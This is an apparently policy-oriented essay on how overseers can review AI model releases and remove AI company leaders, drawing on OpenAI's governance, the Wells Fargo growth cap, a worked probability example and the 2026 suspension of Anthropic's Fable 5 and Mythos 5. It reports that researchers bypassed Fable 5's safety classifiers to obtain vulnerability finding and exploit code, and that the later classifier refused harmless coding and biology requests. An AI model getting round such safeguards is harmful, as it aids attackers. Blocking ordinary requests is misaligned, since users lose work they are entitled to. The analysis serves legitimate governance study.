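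Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026 and gave several reasons to doubt that the foundation was supervising the company closely. One was that every foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company at the time, so the people who were supposed to replace a failing board would mostly have been replacing themselves. OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each had joined both boards and ran a company that was a significant customer of OpenAI.

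The coalition also found no public sign that the foundation had staff to oversee the company, although the foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes. The committee's members are part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the foundation's leaders see its role that way, they may never ask for the engineers that the memorandum entitles the foundation to. Without those engineers, the committee still has to rely on information from the people it is checking.

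Another complaint was that the scope of these rules is unclear. The committee's approval right and the mission-only rule both apply to "safety and security" decisions, but OpenAI has not explained publicly what that term covers. The coalition wanted to know, for instance, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It asked OpenAI to publish the relevant parts of the contract between the company and the foundation, which would clear up much of this.

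OpenAI has since dealt with part of the first complaint. The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. He remains a government adviser but will recuse himself in that role from all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. He is clearly willing to contradict the company in public. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of "a meaningful risk" that people will catastrophically lose control of AI in the very near term, and wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to make that risk acceptable.

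His appointment met the memorandum's requirement for a second director who sits only on the foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company, says this satisfies the minimum but not the intent. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. A majority is six, so even if Kolter and Christiano agreed that the company's leadership should be replaced, they would need the votes of at least four directors who also sit on the company's board. A supporter of the overlap could argue that these directors know the business and could dismiss the chief executive the same day, without first finding new directors. That is an advantage in a crisis, but only if they are willing to admit that their own supervision failed.

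The outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November could ease the shortage of independent information. The committee will benefit most if it can direct some of their work or at least see their findings before a release. But the assessors are not a substitute for permanent staff who answer to the committee.

### Wells Fargo's growth cap

Bank regulators have a longer record of limiting what a company may do while its leadership changes. On 2 February 2018, about 17 months after the scandal over unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo became public, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. It had about $1.95 trillion in assets at that point. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans, and it could choose which businesses to shrink to make room for others. The Fed averaged the bank's assets over two quarters, so a brief surge in deposits would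 not break the cap.

The order gave Wells Fargo 60 days to submit plans for improving its board's oversight and its risk management. After the Fed approved the plans and the bank carried them out, an independent firm would review the results, and the Fed would decide whether to lift the cap. The Fed announced at the same time that Wells Fargo would replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year.

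Wells Fargo consented to the order and agreed to change its board, without the Fed formally removing anyone. To remove directors, the Fed would have had to prove serious misconduct, and directors who had merely supervised badly might well have won. Its power over the bank's business thus helped it change the board when its removal power alone might not have been enough.

The order originally called for the first independent review by the end of September 2018, but the cap lasted seven years and four months. Over that period the assets of JPMorgan Chase, a rival, grew by about 70%. Tim Sloan, who had succeeded John Stumpf as Wells Fargo's chief executive, left in March 2019, and the board's chair, Elizabeth Duke, resigned a year later. Charles Scharf, who came from outside the bank, took over as chief executive in October 2019 and needed more than five years to satisfy the Fed. The Fed lifted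 the cap on 3 June 2025, after concluding that the bank had improved its governance and risk management and completed the outside review, but left the order's other requirements in force.

Replacing directors wasn't enough to fix Wells Fargo quickly. The growth cap mattered because each new set of leaders inherited it and had a strong commercial reason to finish the work needed to lift it. This supports using both powers, although we can't tell from this case how the bank would have fared under only one. A growth cap leaves the existing business running, which is tolerable when the harm is improper fees and unwanted accounts. But limiting an AI developer's new customers would do little about a dangerous model that existing customers already use, so an AI overseer would need the power to halt the model itself.

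### From delay to dismissal

The memorandum doesn't set an order in which OpenAI's overseers should use their powers. Sensibly, they would start with measures that place little burden on the company and involve no accusations, and remove its leaders only if these failed.

| Step | Who would act at OpenAI | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more evidence | Safety committee | The answers are late, incomplete or worrying |
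| Delay the release | Safety committee | The company doesn't fix the problem |
| Require safeguards or a narrower release | Safety committee | The safeguards fail or the company breaks a condition |
| Halt the release | Safety committee | The same failing recurs in later models |
| Investigate the leaders and warn them in writing | Foundation's board | They ignore the warning |
| Have the chief executive dismissed, replacing directors who refuse | Foundation's board, through the company's board | |

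Kolter's testimony shows the committee using the first two steps. Suppose the committee delayed a model because the company's monitoring missed too many attempts to misuse the model. If the company improved the monitoring, the matter would end there. But if it released the next model with the same weakness, the committee could halt that release and the foundation could ask who had decided not to fix the problem.

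The overseer would sometimes have to skip steps. A model that might help someone start an epidemic calls for an immediate halt, even if its developer has a perfect record. A chief executive who conceals a test result should face an investigation at once, even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the committee can't do its work without honest reports. The number of halts alone is a poor guide to a chief executive's conduct, because a company with the most capable models will probably face more of them than its rivals, and a chief executive who brings hard cases to the committee early may be behaving well.

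The foundation should halt the model before starting to replace the leadership. Otherwise, executives who expected to lose their jobs could still launch it. The halt should stay in place until the new leaders have dealt with the danger. The overseer should also state what would end each measure, as the Fed did for Wells Fargo, so that the company has a reason to cooperate.

### Fear, hesitation and taking control

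Managers may fear a body that holds both powers and obey it even when it is wrong. Wells Fargo had another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which in April 2018 reserved the right to change the bank's executives and directors. On 12 March 2019, the day Sloan testified to Congress, the agency publicly said it was disappointed with the bank's progress. He announced his departure 16 days later. Other pressures on him were also intense, and he may have deserved to go, but the agency didn't have to prove anything against him. An AI company might similarly drop a useful and reasonably safe model because a committee member showed disapproval, and nobody would have to justify the decision.

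Some fear of the overseer is useful as a deterrent, but the greater danger is that frightened staff will stop reporting bad news. Since 1976 NASA, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, has run American aviation's confidential system for reporting mistakes and near misses, because pilots are reluctant to confess to the agency that can take away their licences. An overseer of AI could similarly let staff report problems to people who have no say in dismissals. It could also promise never to remove anyone for honestly reporting a bad result, and put its requests in writing so that managers can challenge them.

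The opposite worry is that an overseer with both powers will use neither. If everyone knows a halt may lead to a dismissal, even a short delay looks like an accusation, and a committee that wants good relations with the company may avoid ordering one. The overseer may also have chosen the leaders it has to judge. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, so a finding that they had been reckless would reflect badly on the foundation.

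The foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate. Not For Private Gain put the foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and halting a major product could reduce that. The foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The foundation would spend the money on charitable work, which makes the incentive more respectable but not necessarily weaker. OpenAI could reduce the bias by having the committee review every major model on a fixed schedule and publish a short account of each result. Delays would then look like a normal part of testing, and the attorneys general could see a long run of approvals.

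An overseer could also end up running the company, because almost any choice about a general-purpose model can affect safety, from its training data to the price of access. A committee that ruled on all of these while its parent chose the directors would be reviewing its own decisions. The Fed partly avoided this at Wells Fargo by capping the bank's size and letting the bank decide how to stay under the cap. A safety committee could do the same by specifying the result it wants, such as a model that reliably stays within the scope of its instructions, and letting the engineers decide how to achieve it.

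For now, the overseer seems unlikely to take over OpenAI, because a part-time committee with no known staff of its own could not run a company of that size. The company is more likely to influence the committee, leading directors who sit on both boards to judge the company's releases much as its managers do.

Giving review and removal to separate bodies would reduce several of these risks. A regulator could halt a model while a trust with no financial stake decided whether the leaders should stay. Staff could then speak more freely to the regulator, which would have no appointments of its own to defend. But the trust would need the regulator's evidence, which might be confidential, and each body could wait for the other to act. Anthropic is already partly under such an arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the directors, and the European Commission can restrict a model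 within the EU. If the Commission did so, the trustees would have an independent finding to put to the board, but they would still have to decide for themselves whether it justified removing anyone.

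## Are unsafe releases single errors or the work of a poor decision-maker?

A developer might release a dangerous model because its leader made an isolated mistake, because the leader habitually takes too much risk, or because rivals were about to launch something similar. If the mistake was isolated, outsiders can overturn the release and keep a leader whose other decisions are sound. Replacing the leader makes more sense when the risk-taking is habitual, since that leader would otherwise make more bad releases, including some that a reviewer would miss. Neither remedy relieves competitive pressure, which a successor would also face.

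### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A developer considers ten candidate models a year, of which 5% are unsafe, so it has an unsafe candidate every two years on average. A careful leader releases 10% of the unsafe candidates, perhaps because the tests missed the danger, while a careless leader releases 50%. Of the people who might hold the job, 30% are careless, and the overseer can't tell in advance which ones.

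Before anything goes wrong, the chance that the leader would release a given unsafe model is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%. If there is one unsafe candidate every two years on average, the overseer should expect 0.11 unsafe releases a year, or about one every nine years.

If the developer releases an unsafe model, the chance that this leader is careless rises from 30% to 15/22, or 68%, because careless leaders account for 15 of those 22 percentage points. After two unsafe releases, the chance rises to 91%, because careless leaders account for 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075 of the total probability of 0.082, and other leaders account for 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.007.

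If the leader stays after the first unsafe release, the overseer should expect 0.5 × (0.68 × 50% + 0.32 × 10%), or 0.19 unsafe releases a year. A new leader from the same pool brings this back to 0.11. That is a large improvement, but it comes late, because a careless leader in this example goes four years on average before the first unsafe release, and replacing the leader doesn't undo the harm from that release. A clean record is also weak evidence of care. One year without an unsafe release lowers the chance that the leader is careless only from 30% to 26%, and five such years lower it to 13%.

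Dismissing every leader after one unsafe release would also be unfair to the 32% who were careful but unlucky. The overseer would do better to investigate the first unsafe release than to wait for a second. Suppose careless leaders had overruled their testers in 80% of their unsafe releases and careful leaders in only 20%. Finding that the leader had overruled the testers would raise the chance that the leader was careless from 68% to 90%, almost as much as a second unsafe release would. Finding that the testers had seen no problem would lower that chance to 35%.

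A reviewer who catches 60% of the unsafe models that the leader would have released cuts the expected number of unsafe releases from 0.11 to 0.04 a year, starting in the first year and before any harm occurs. Leaders might take less care because they expect the reviewer to catch their mistakes, but they would have to approve 55% of unsafe models, up from 22%, to cancel the benefit. If the reviewer also wrongly holds 10% of safe models, that is about one of the 9.5 safe candidates each year, or roughly 14 for every unsafe model stopped. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on how long each hold lasts.

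These false alarms also limit what an overseer can learn about the leader from a reviewer's decisions. Because most holds are mistakes, a hold raises the chance that the leader is careless from 30% to only 32%. If further tests confirm that the model was unsafe and that the leader would have released it, the chance rises to 68%, the same as if the leader had released it. So an overseer with both powers can learn about a leader without waiting for a disaster, provided someone checks whether the holds were justified.

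All of this assumes that a new leader comes from the same pool, and so has a 30% chance of being careless. If the successor is instead no more careful than the person they replace, perhaps because the directors promote a deputy with the same outlook, dismissal leaves the expected number of unsafe releases at 0.19 a year. The table gives the expected number in each case.

| Situation | Neither power | Removal only | Review only | Both |
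|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe release so far | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| After one unsafe release, successor from the same pool | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After one unsafe release, successor no more careful | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Review looks better than removal throughout the table, partly because the example assumes the reviewer is good at detecting unsafe releases. A reviewer who caught only 20% would cut unsafe releases from 0.19 to 0.15, and replacing the leader with someone from the same pool would be more effective.

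### Choosing good leaders and punishing bad ones

The example leaves out deterrence, the other way removal could make releases safer. Political scientists have long debated whether elections work mainly by selecting good politicians or by punishing poor performance. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) defines one person as accountable to another if they are obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can punish or reward them for how they do it. Chief executives are accountable to their boards in this sense. Fearon argues that elections make more sense as a way to select good politicians, because voters see little of what politicians do and struggle to judge whether it serves the public.

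An overseer of AI developers has the same difficulty. Punishing recklessness and choosing the best leader can call for different decisions. If the overseer wants to punish, it should dismiss a leader after a reckless release even when the likely successor is no better, because otherwise the next leader won't take the threat of dismissal seriously. If it wants the best available leader, it should keep the current one unless it expects the successor to be better.

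The threat of dismissal deters less when a replacement would be no better. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) points out that in the early models of elections as punishment, all politicians have the same character. Voters therefore gain nothing by replacing one with another, and the threat works only if they do so anyway. A board would find it even harder to follow through, because replacing a chief executive is expensive and disruptive. A leader who knows that the board has no better candidate may not fear dismissal much.

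When deterrence works, it also makes selection harder. Suppose fear of dismissal leads careless leaders to release 30% of unsafe models instead of 50%. The expected number of unsafe releases falls from 0.11 to 0.08 a year without anyone losing their job. But an unsafe release then raises the chance that the leader is careless to only 56%, instead of 68%, because careless leaders now behave more like careful ones. An overseer should usually accept this trade, since preventing unsafe releases matters more than judging the leader's character accurately. However, a leader who is careful only under threat may be less careful with decisions the overseer doesn't see.

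### When removable leaders do what is popular

Maskin and Tirole also show how the threat of removal can make decisions worse. In their model, an official chooses between two actions in each of two periods. The official knows which action is right, but the public only thinks one of them more likely to be, with a probability *p* of more than one half. A share *π* of officials, also more than half, want what the public would want if it were fully informed, and the rest want the opposite. After the first decision, the public either keeps the official or picks a new one.

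Officials want to get their own way, because they want to leave a legacy, and they also enjoy holding office. Maskin and Tirole compare these motives using *δ*, the value an official places on staying for the second period divided by the value they place on making their preferred choice in the first. An official with *δ* above 1 would rather keep the job than make the choice they believe in. Maskin and Tirole use *q* for the probability that the public learns whether the first decision was right before it decides whether to keep the official.

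If *q* is zero and *δ* is above 1, officials choose the popular action whatever they know, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. The first decision is then right with probability *p*. Because every official acts the same way, the public learns nothing about the one in office, so the second decision is right with probability *π*. The expected number of right decisions is *p* + *π*. Making both decisions itself would give the public 2*p*, and appointing an official it couldn't remove would give 2*π*. The better of these is at least as good as *p* + *π*. If *δ* is below 1, officials follow their own judgment, and the power to remove them helps because their choices reveal something about what they want.

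Quick feedback can make officials' desire to keep their jobs an advantage. When *δ* × *q* is more than 1, officials may do best by making the right decision, whatever they want personally, because the public is likely enough to find out before the vote. For an official with a *δ* of 3, the chance of that must be more than one in three. With slower feedback, the same official may go back to doing what is popular.

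The popular choice for an AI company's chief executive is whatever the people who can remove them favour before seeing the evidence. Directors who worry about revenue will favour a release, and the chief executive may go along with them even when test results suggest the model is dangerous. Trustees who worry about catastrophe may favour a delay, and the chief executive may then withhold a useful model even when test results support releasing it.

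It may take months to discover that a release was unsafe, but if the company holds a model back, nobody may ever learn whether it would have done harm. Maskin and Tirole assume that feedback is equally likely after either choice. Without that assumption, a leader who answers to a very cautious overseer can hold back too many models with little risk of being found wrong. A leader who panders to impatient investors is more likely to be found out, but only if the harm appears while the leader still has the job.

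Maskin and Tirole also consider officials who must put in effort to find out which action is right. A removable official has less reason to make that effort, since doing what is popular requires no research. They conclude that technical decisions, and decisions whose results are slow to appear, may suit people whom the public can't easily remove. Release decisions are both technical and slow to show their results. But Maskin and Tirole also conclude that the most important decisions suit removable officials, who are more likely to follow their own judgment when their legacy is at stake. This is less reassuring for AI, because a leader may want to be remembered for building the most powerful system first.

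The best answer to pandering is probably better feedback. Maskin and Tirole recommend independent evaluators who report on officials' performance but don't share their power. They suggest making the evaluators hard to remove, since otherwise they might pander too. Evaluators of an AI company could report within weeks on whether a release decision was reasonable given the test results, long before anyone knew the model's effects in the world. The overseer could then judge the chief executive on how well they weighed the evidence. This would be fairer than judging them on whether a disaster happened, and would give them less reason to guess what the overseer wanted to hear.

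### Evidence that managers differ

Removing leaders can improve selection only if leaders differ and the differences last. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) looked for such differences by following managers who moved between large American companies from 1969 to 1999. Their sample covered about 600 companies and slightly over 500 top managers, each of whom had worked for at least three years at each of two or more companies. They first predicted each company's policies from its usual behaviour, the year and changing circumstances such as its size. Then they tested whether knowing who its managers were improved the prediction.

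Adding the managers to the model raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average, including about 11 points for the number of acquisitions and 2 points for the level of debt. The average company made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. When managers were ranked by their effect on acquisitions, one a quarter of the way up the ranking reduced that number by 0.49, while one three-quarters of the way up increased it by 0.44.

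Two of their checks are relevant to replacing decision-makers. Managers took part of their style with them, since a manager associated with 1% more debt than expected at one company was associated with about half a per cent more at the next. When Bertrand and Schoar repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second company three years early, the effect almost disappeared, so the company's policies changed only after the manager arrived. But companies don't choose managers at random. A board that already wants to expand may hire someone known for making acquisitions, and Bertrand and Schoar say they are not estimating how much of the change a manager causes.

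Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, dealt with this problem by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to company policy. The company's policies changed no more than usual after these departures. Small (2011), in *Managers Who Lack Style*, described an earlier version of the research, which covered 8,615 companies. It examined departures caused by death, health problems and some retirements, and found no significant effect on growth, investment, debt or profitability. But when chief executives left for other reasons, Fee and colleagues found unusually large changes in policy, especially where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. This result favors removal, because an overseer who dismisses a reckless leader is trying to change the company's policy and can choose a successor who will do so. It also suggests that dismissal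 alone may change little if the overseer has no say over the successor.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results and mostly found weaker effects. When they randomly assigned managers to companies where they had never worked, the managers' identities appeared to matter about as much as in the real data, so much of the apparent effect could be an artefact of the statistical method. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables*, replied that this test can also mislead. In simulated companies whose managers did differ, randomly assigned managers could still appear to matter as much as the actual ones when few managers changed jobs. The criticism weakens the evidence for Bertrand and Schoar's estimates but doesn't show that managers are interchangeable.

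Newer studies with different methods suggest that some chief executives are better for their companies than others. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) examines 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. Over the four days around the announcement of a sudden death, the share price fell by about 1% on average, which could easily be chance. But a tenth of the companies lost at least 13% and another tenth gained at least 11%, almost twice the swings in an ordinary period. Investors also seem to have known which chief executives were good for their companies. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

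Jenter and colleagues agree with Fee and colleagues that performance doesn't change on average, but argue that this is because large gains at some firms offset large losses at others. They found no unusual spread in performance after the deaths of chief executives who had been ill, and they note that Fee and colleagues had combined these deaths with sudden ones. Combining them may explain much of the disagreement.

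Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *CEOs and Firm Performance*, studied all companies in Hungary from 1992 to 2022. They compared real changes of chief executive with fake ones that they assigned at random to companies whose leadership was stable. A chief executive who was better than the previous one raised the company's performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%. They still found a modest effect after guarding against the problem that Jarosiewicz and Ross identified.

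### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Leaders may matter more at AI developers than at most companies. Jenter and colleagues found that changes in share prices varied especially widely after the sudden deaths of founders. Prices fell by 5.9% on average when a young founder died and rose by 7.0% when an old one did. Founders still run both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos argue on theoretical grounds that small differences in managers' expertise can lead to very different company behaviour in complex businesses, because managers have limited attention to direct. A chief executive who understands sales better than model testing might, for instance, ask many questions about a launch date and few about a safety report.

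However, these studies measured profits, debt, acquisitions and share prices, and none measured product safety. A leader who is good for stockholders may be careless about risks to everyone else, so a share price is a poor guide to whom a safety overseer should dismiss. There are also too few leading AI developers, and too few changes of leadership among them, to repeat these studies on them. Jenter and colleagues found that age, tenure and other observable characteristics explained only a small part of investors' reactions, so an overseer may not be able to identify a careful successor from qualifications.

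Someone below the chief executive may have the most influence on whether a release is safe. Bertrand and Schoar found that managers below the chief executive and chief financial officer, especially division heads and chief operating officers, had a strong effect on acquisitions. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be the person who runs research or decides how much time testers get. An overseer who replaced only the chief executive could leave that person's habits unchanged.

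The value of removal also depends heavily on how much leaders differ. The worked example assumes that careless leaders release unsafe models five times as often as careful ones. None of these studies supports that assumption. If the rates were instead 30% and 20%, one unsafe release would raise the chance that the leader is careless only from 30% to 39%. Replacing the leader would then cut the expected number of unsafe releases from 0.120 to 0.115 a year, which would prevent about one every 220 years, compared with one every 13 years under the original assumptions. A defender of removal therefore needs evidence that a particular leader is much more reckless than the likely replacement, not just general evidence that leaders differ.

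### Pressure that a successor would inherit

Some unsafe releases may have little to do with the leader. OpenAI's rule on adjusting its safeguards and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise of adequate safeguards both took rivals into account. Because the two companies have such different leaders and structures, competition is a more likely cause of these policies than either leader's character.

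Suppose that in the worked example, competition pushed every leader, whatever their temperament, to release 22% of unsafe models. The developer would still release 0.11 unsafe models a year, but outsiders would learn nothing about the leader from an unsafe release, and replacing the leader would not reduce the number. A reviewer who caught 60% of these releases would, however, cut the number to 0.04 a year.

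Yet the reviewer would leave in place the competitive pressure that also affects how much time engineers spend making a model safe before anyone proposes to release it. If haste doubled the share of unsafe candidates from 5% to 10%, the same reviewer would let through about 0.09 unsafe models a year, twice as many as before. A public reviewer with authority over every developer would ease the pressure, but companies would still race to have the first model ready for review. Overseers who could remove decision-makers would have to be equally strict at every major developer to ease it as much, because one lenient overseer would keep the pressure on the other developers.

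A company under competitive pressure can still choose caution, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That is a reason to hold leaders responsible for what they release and to compare them with others in the same position. If several developers with different leaders make the same kind of unsafe release within a few months, replacing one leader will probably change little. The leader is a more likely cause when one developer repeatedly makes such releases while rivals with similar models hold back, especially if the problems began soon after that person took over.

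If an overseer concludes that pressure is the main cause, it can impose conditions on the company that stay in force when the leader changes, as the growth cap at Wells Fargo did. For example, a developer might have to finish a set of tests before releasing any new model, so that neglecting the tests would delay the release no matter who was in charge.

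## Can an outside reviewer judge a release well and in time?

The worked example assumed a reviewer who catches 60% of unsafe releases and wrongly holds 10% of safe models. Nobody knows whether a real reviewer would do as well. The closest thing to a trial was in June 2026, when the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of such controls on a specific frontier model.

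### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Before the launch, Anthropic's own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards.

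Researchers at Amazon then found a way around them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

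Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that this second letter made no exception for Fable 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 began returning to customers the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and fix weaknesses on its own initiative, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious activity.

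The government and the company give very different accounts of why this happened. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Officials said they had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI, and that the company then brushed off their concerns. They also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking abilities.

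A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source said Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It objected that recalling a product over one narrow bypass would stop all new releases by leading developers if the same standard were applied to everyone.

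Anthropic later tested its claim that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. This is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, although it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have done, because those examples were easy tasks. A more informative experiment would use the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and older models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the officials say that it exposed all of them, but the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders tell who is right.

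### Export law as a way to recall a model

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for transactions that previously didn't require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductor equipment to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

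Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Lutnick's letter had a sound legal basis. Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied the order to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked him whether the department had followed that statute's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Most of the twelve questions in their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), are about the standard and evidence behind the decision.

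It is also doubtful that letting a foreigner use a chatbot counts as an export. Inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign person, which usually means handing over something like source code. Fable 5's users see its answers but never its weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could argue that a foreign rival might train a copy of a model on its answers to an enormous number of questions, a method called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. But the rules on releases to foreigners exclude compiled software, even though an engineer can laboriously turn it back into source code, so the mere possibility of copying a product doesn't seem to make its use an export. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted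 the controls.

Export law was also a poor fit for the danger, because a criminal in Ohio could have misused the bypass as easily as one abroad. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have kept a British hospital's security team from using Fable 5 while still allowing the American criminal to use it. A power designed for reviewing releases would let officials order the narrower remedy they presumably wanted, such as blocking a kind of request until the developer repaired the safeguard.

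### Was this good review?

The government acted quickly, and there is a serious case for what it did. Anthropic had described this class of model as too dangerous for general release, and had said that Mythos 5 was better than nearly every human expert at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A well-placed company then reported a way around the safeguards. If the bypass had been as broad as officials believed, attackers could have used it during the days a fuller investigation would have taken, and nobody could have taken back what they learned.

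Urgency doesn't excuse the lack of reasons, though. Lutnick's letter contained no specific explanation of the danger, and at first officials described the evidence to Anthropic only verbally. It was sensible to keep the details from the public while the bypass still worked, but officials should have shared them with the company that had to fix it, because every day spent guessing prolonged both the danger and the outage. Anthropic believed it had identified the relevant report within hours, and it later reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

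There was also no clear way to appeal. Courts can review most export-control decisions only on narrow grounds, so negotiation was probably Anthropic's quickest way to get the restriction lifted. The officials who had imposed it also decided when to lift it, and they had published no criteria for that decision. The four House members asked who could restore access and on what timetable, which suggests that even well-informed legislators didn't know.

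It is unclear how good the government's own assessment was. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said no other agencies had done a review and that none was required. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's model testers. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That may be compatible with Kessler's account, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious hole. Without CAISI's findings, outsiders can't judge whether the hole was serious enough to justify a recall.

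Fable 5 came back somewhat safer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* relays complaints from users that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the new classifier made Fable 5 less useful while doing little to hinder attackers.

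It is also unclear whether the repair required a suspension. Anthropic could have trained the classifier while the model stayed online, and says it was willing to fix problems. Officials who thought the company wasn't taking them seriously had reason to want a stronger incentive. They could have shown Anthropic the evidence on Friday, set a deadline for a fix, and suspended the model only if the company didn't meet it. That would have been better unless they had good evidence that the bypass gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere.

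The case also complicates the argument for relying on tests before release. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but the finding that led to the suspension came from another company after launch. The earlier testers may have missed the technique or considered it minor. Either way, a reviewer whose work ended at release would not have seen the later finding.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

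While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the most capable of which was Sol. This time the government acted before the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to start with a small set of approved partners. The government had never made such a request of an American developer before a launch.

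OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 organisations access on 26 June. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman had told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", but OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default". The public got the models on 9 July, after OpenAI said the government had given it a green light.

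The delay lasted 13 days and interrupted nobody's existing service, so it was less disruptive than the intervention against Anthropic, but it is even harder to evaluate. OpenAI's own tests had put Sol below its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, since the model found the beginnings of exploits for the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. The government did not publish its own threshold. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, notes that he didn't say what they were. They could have been important repairs or small concessions that let everyone declare success.

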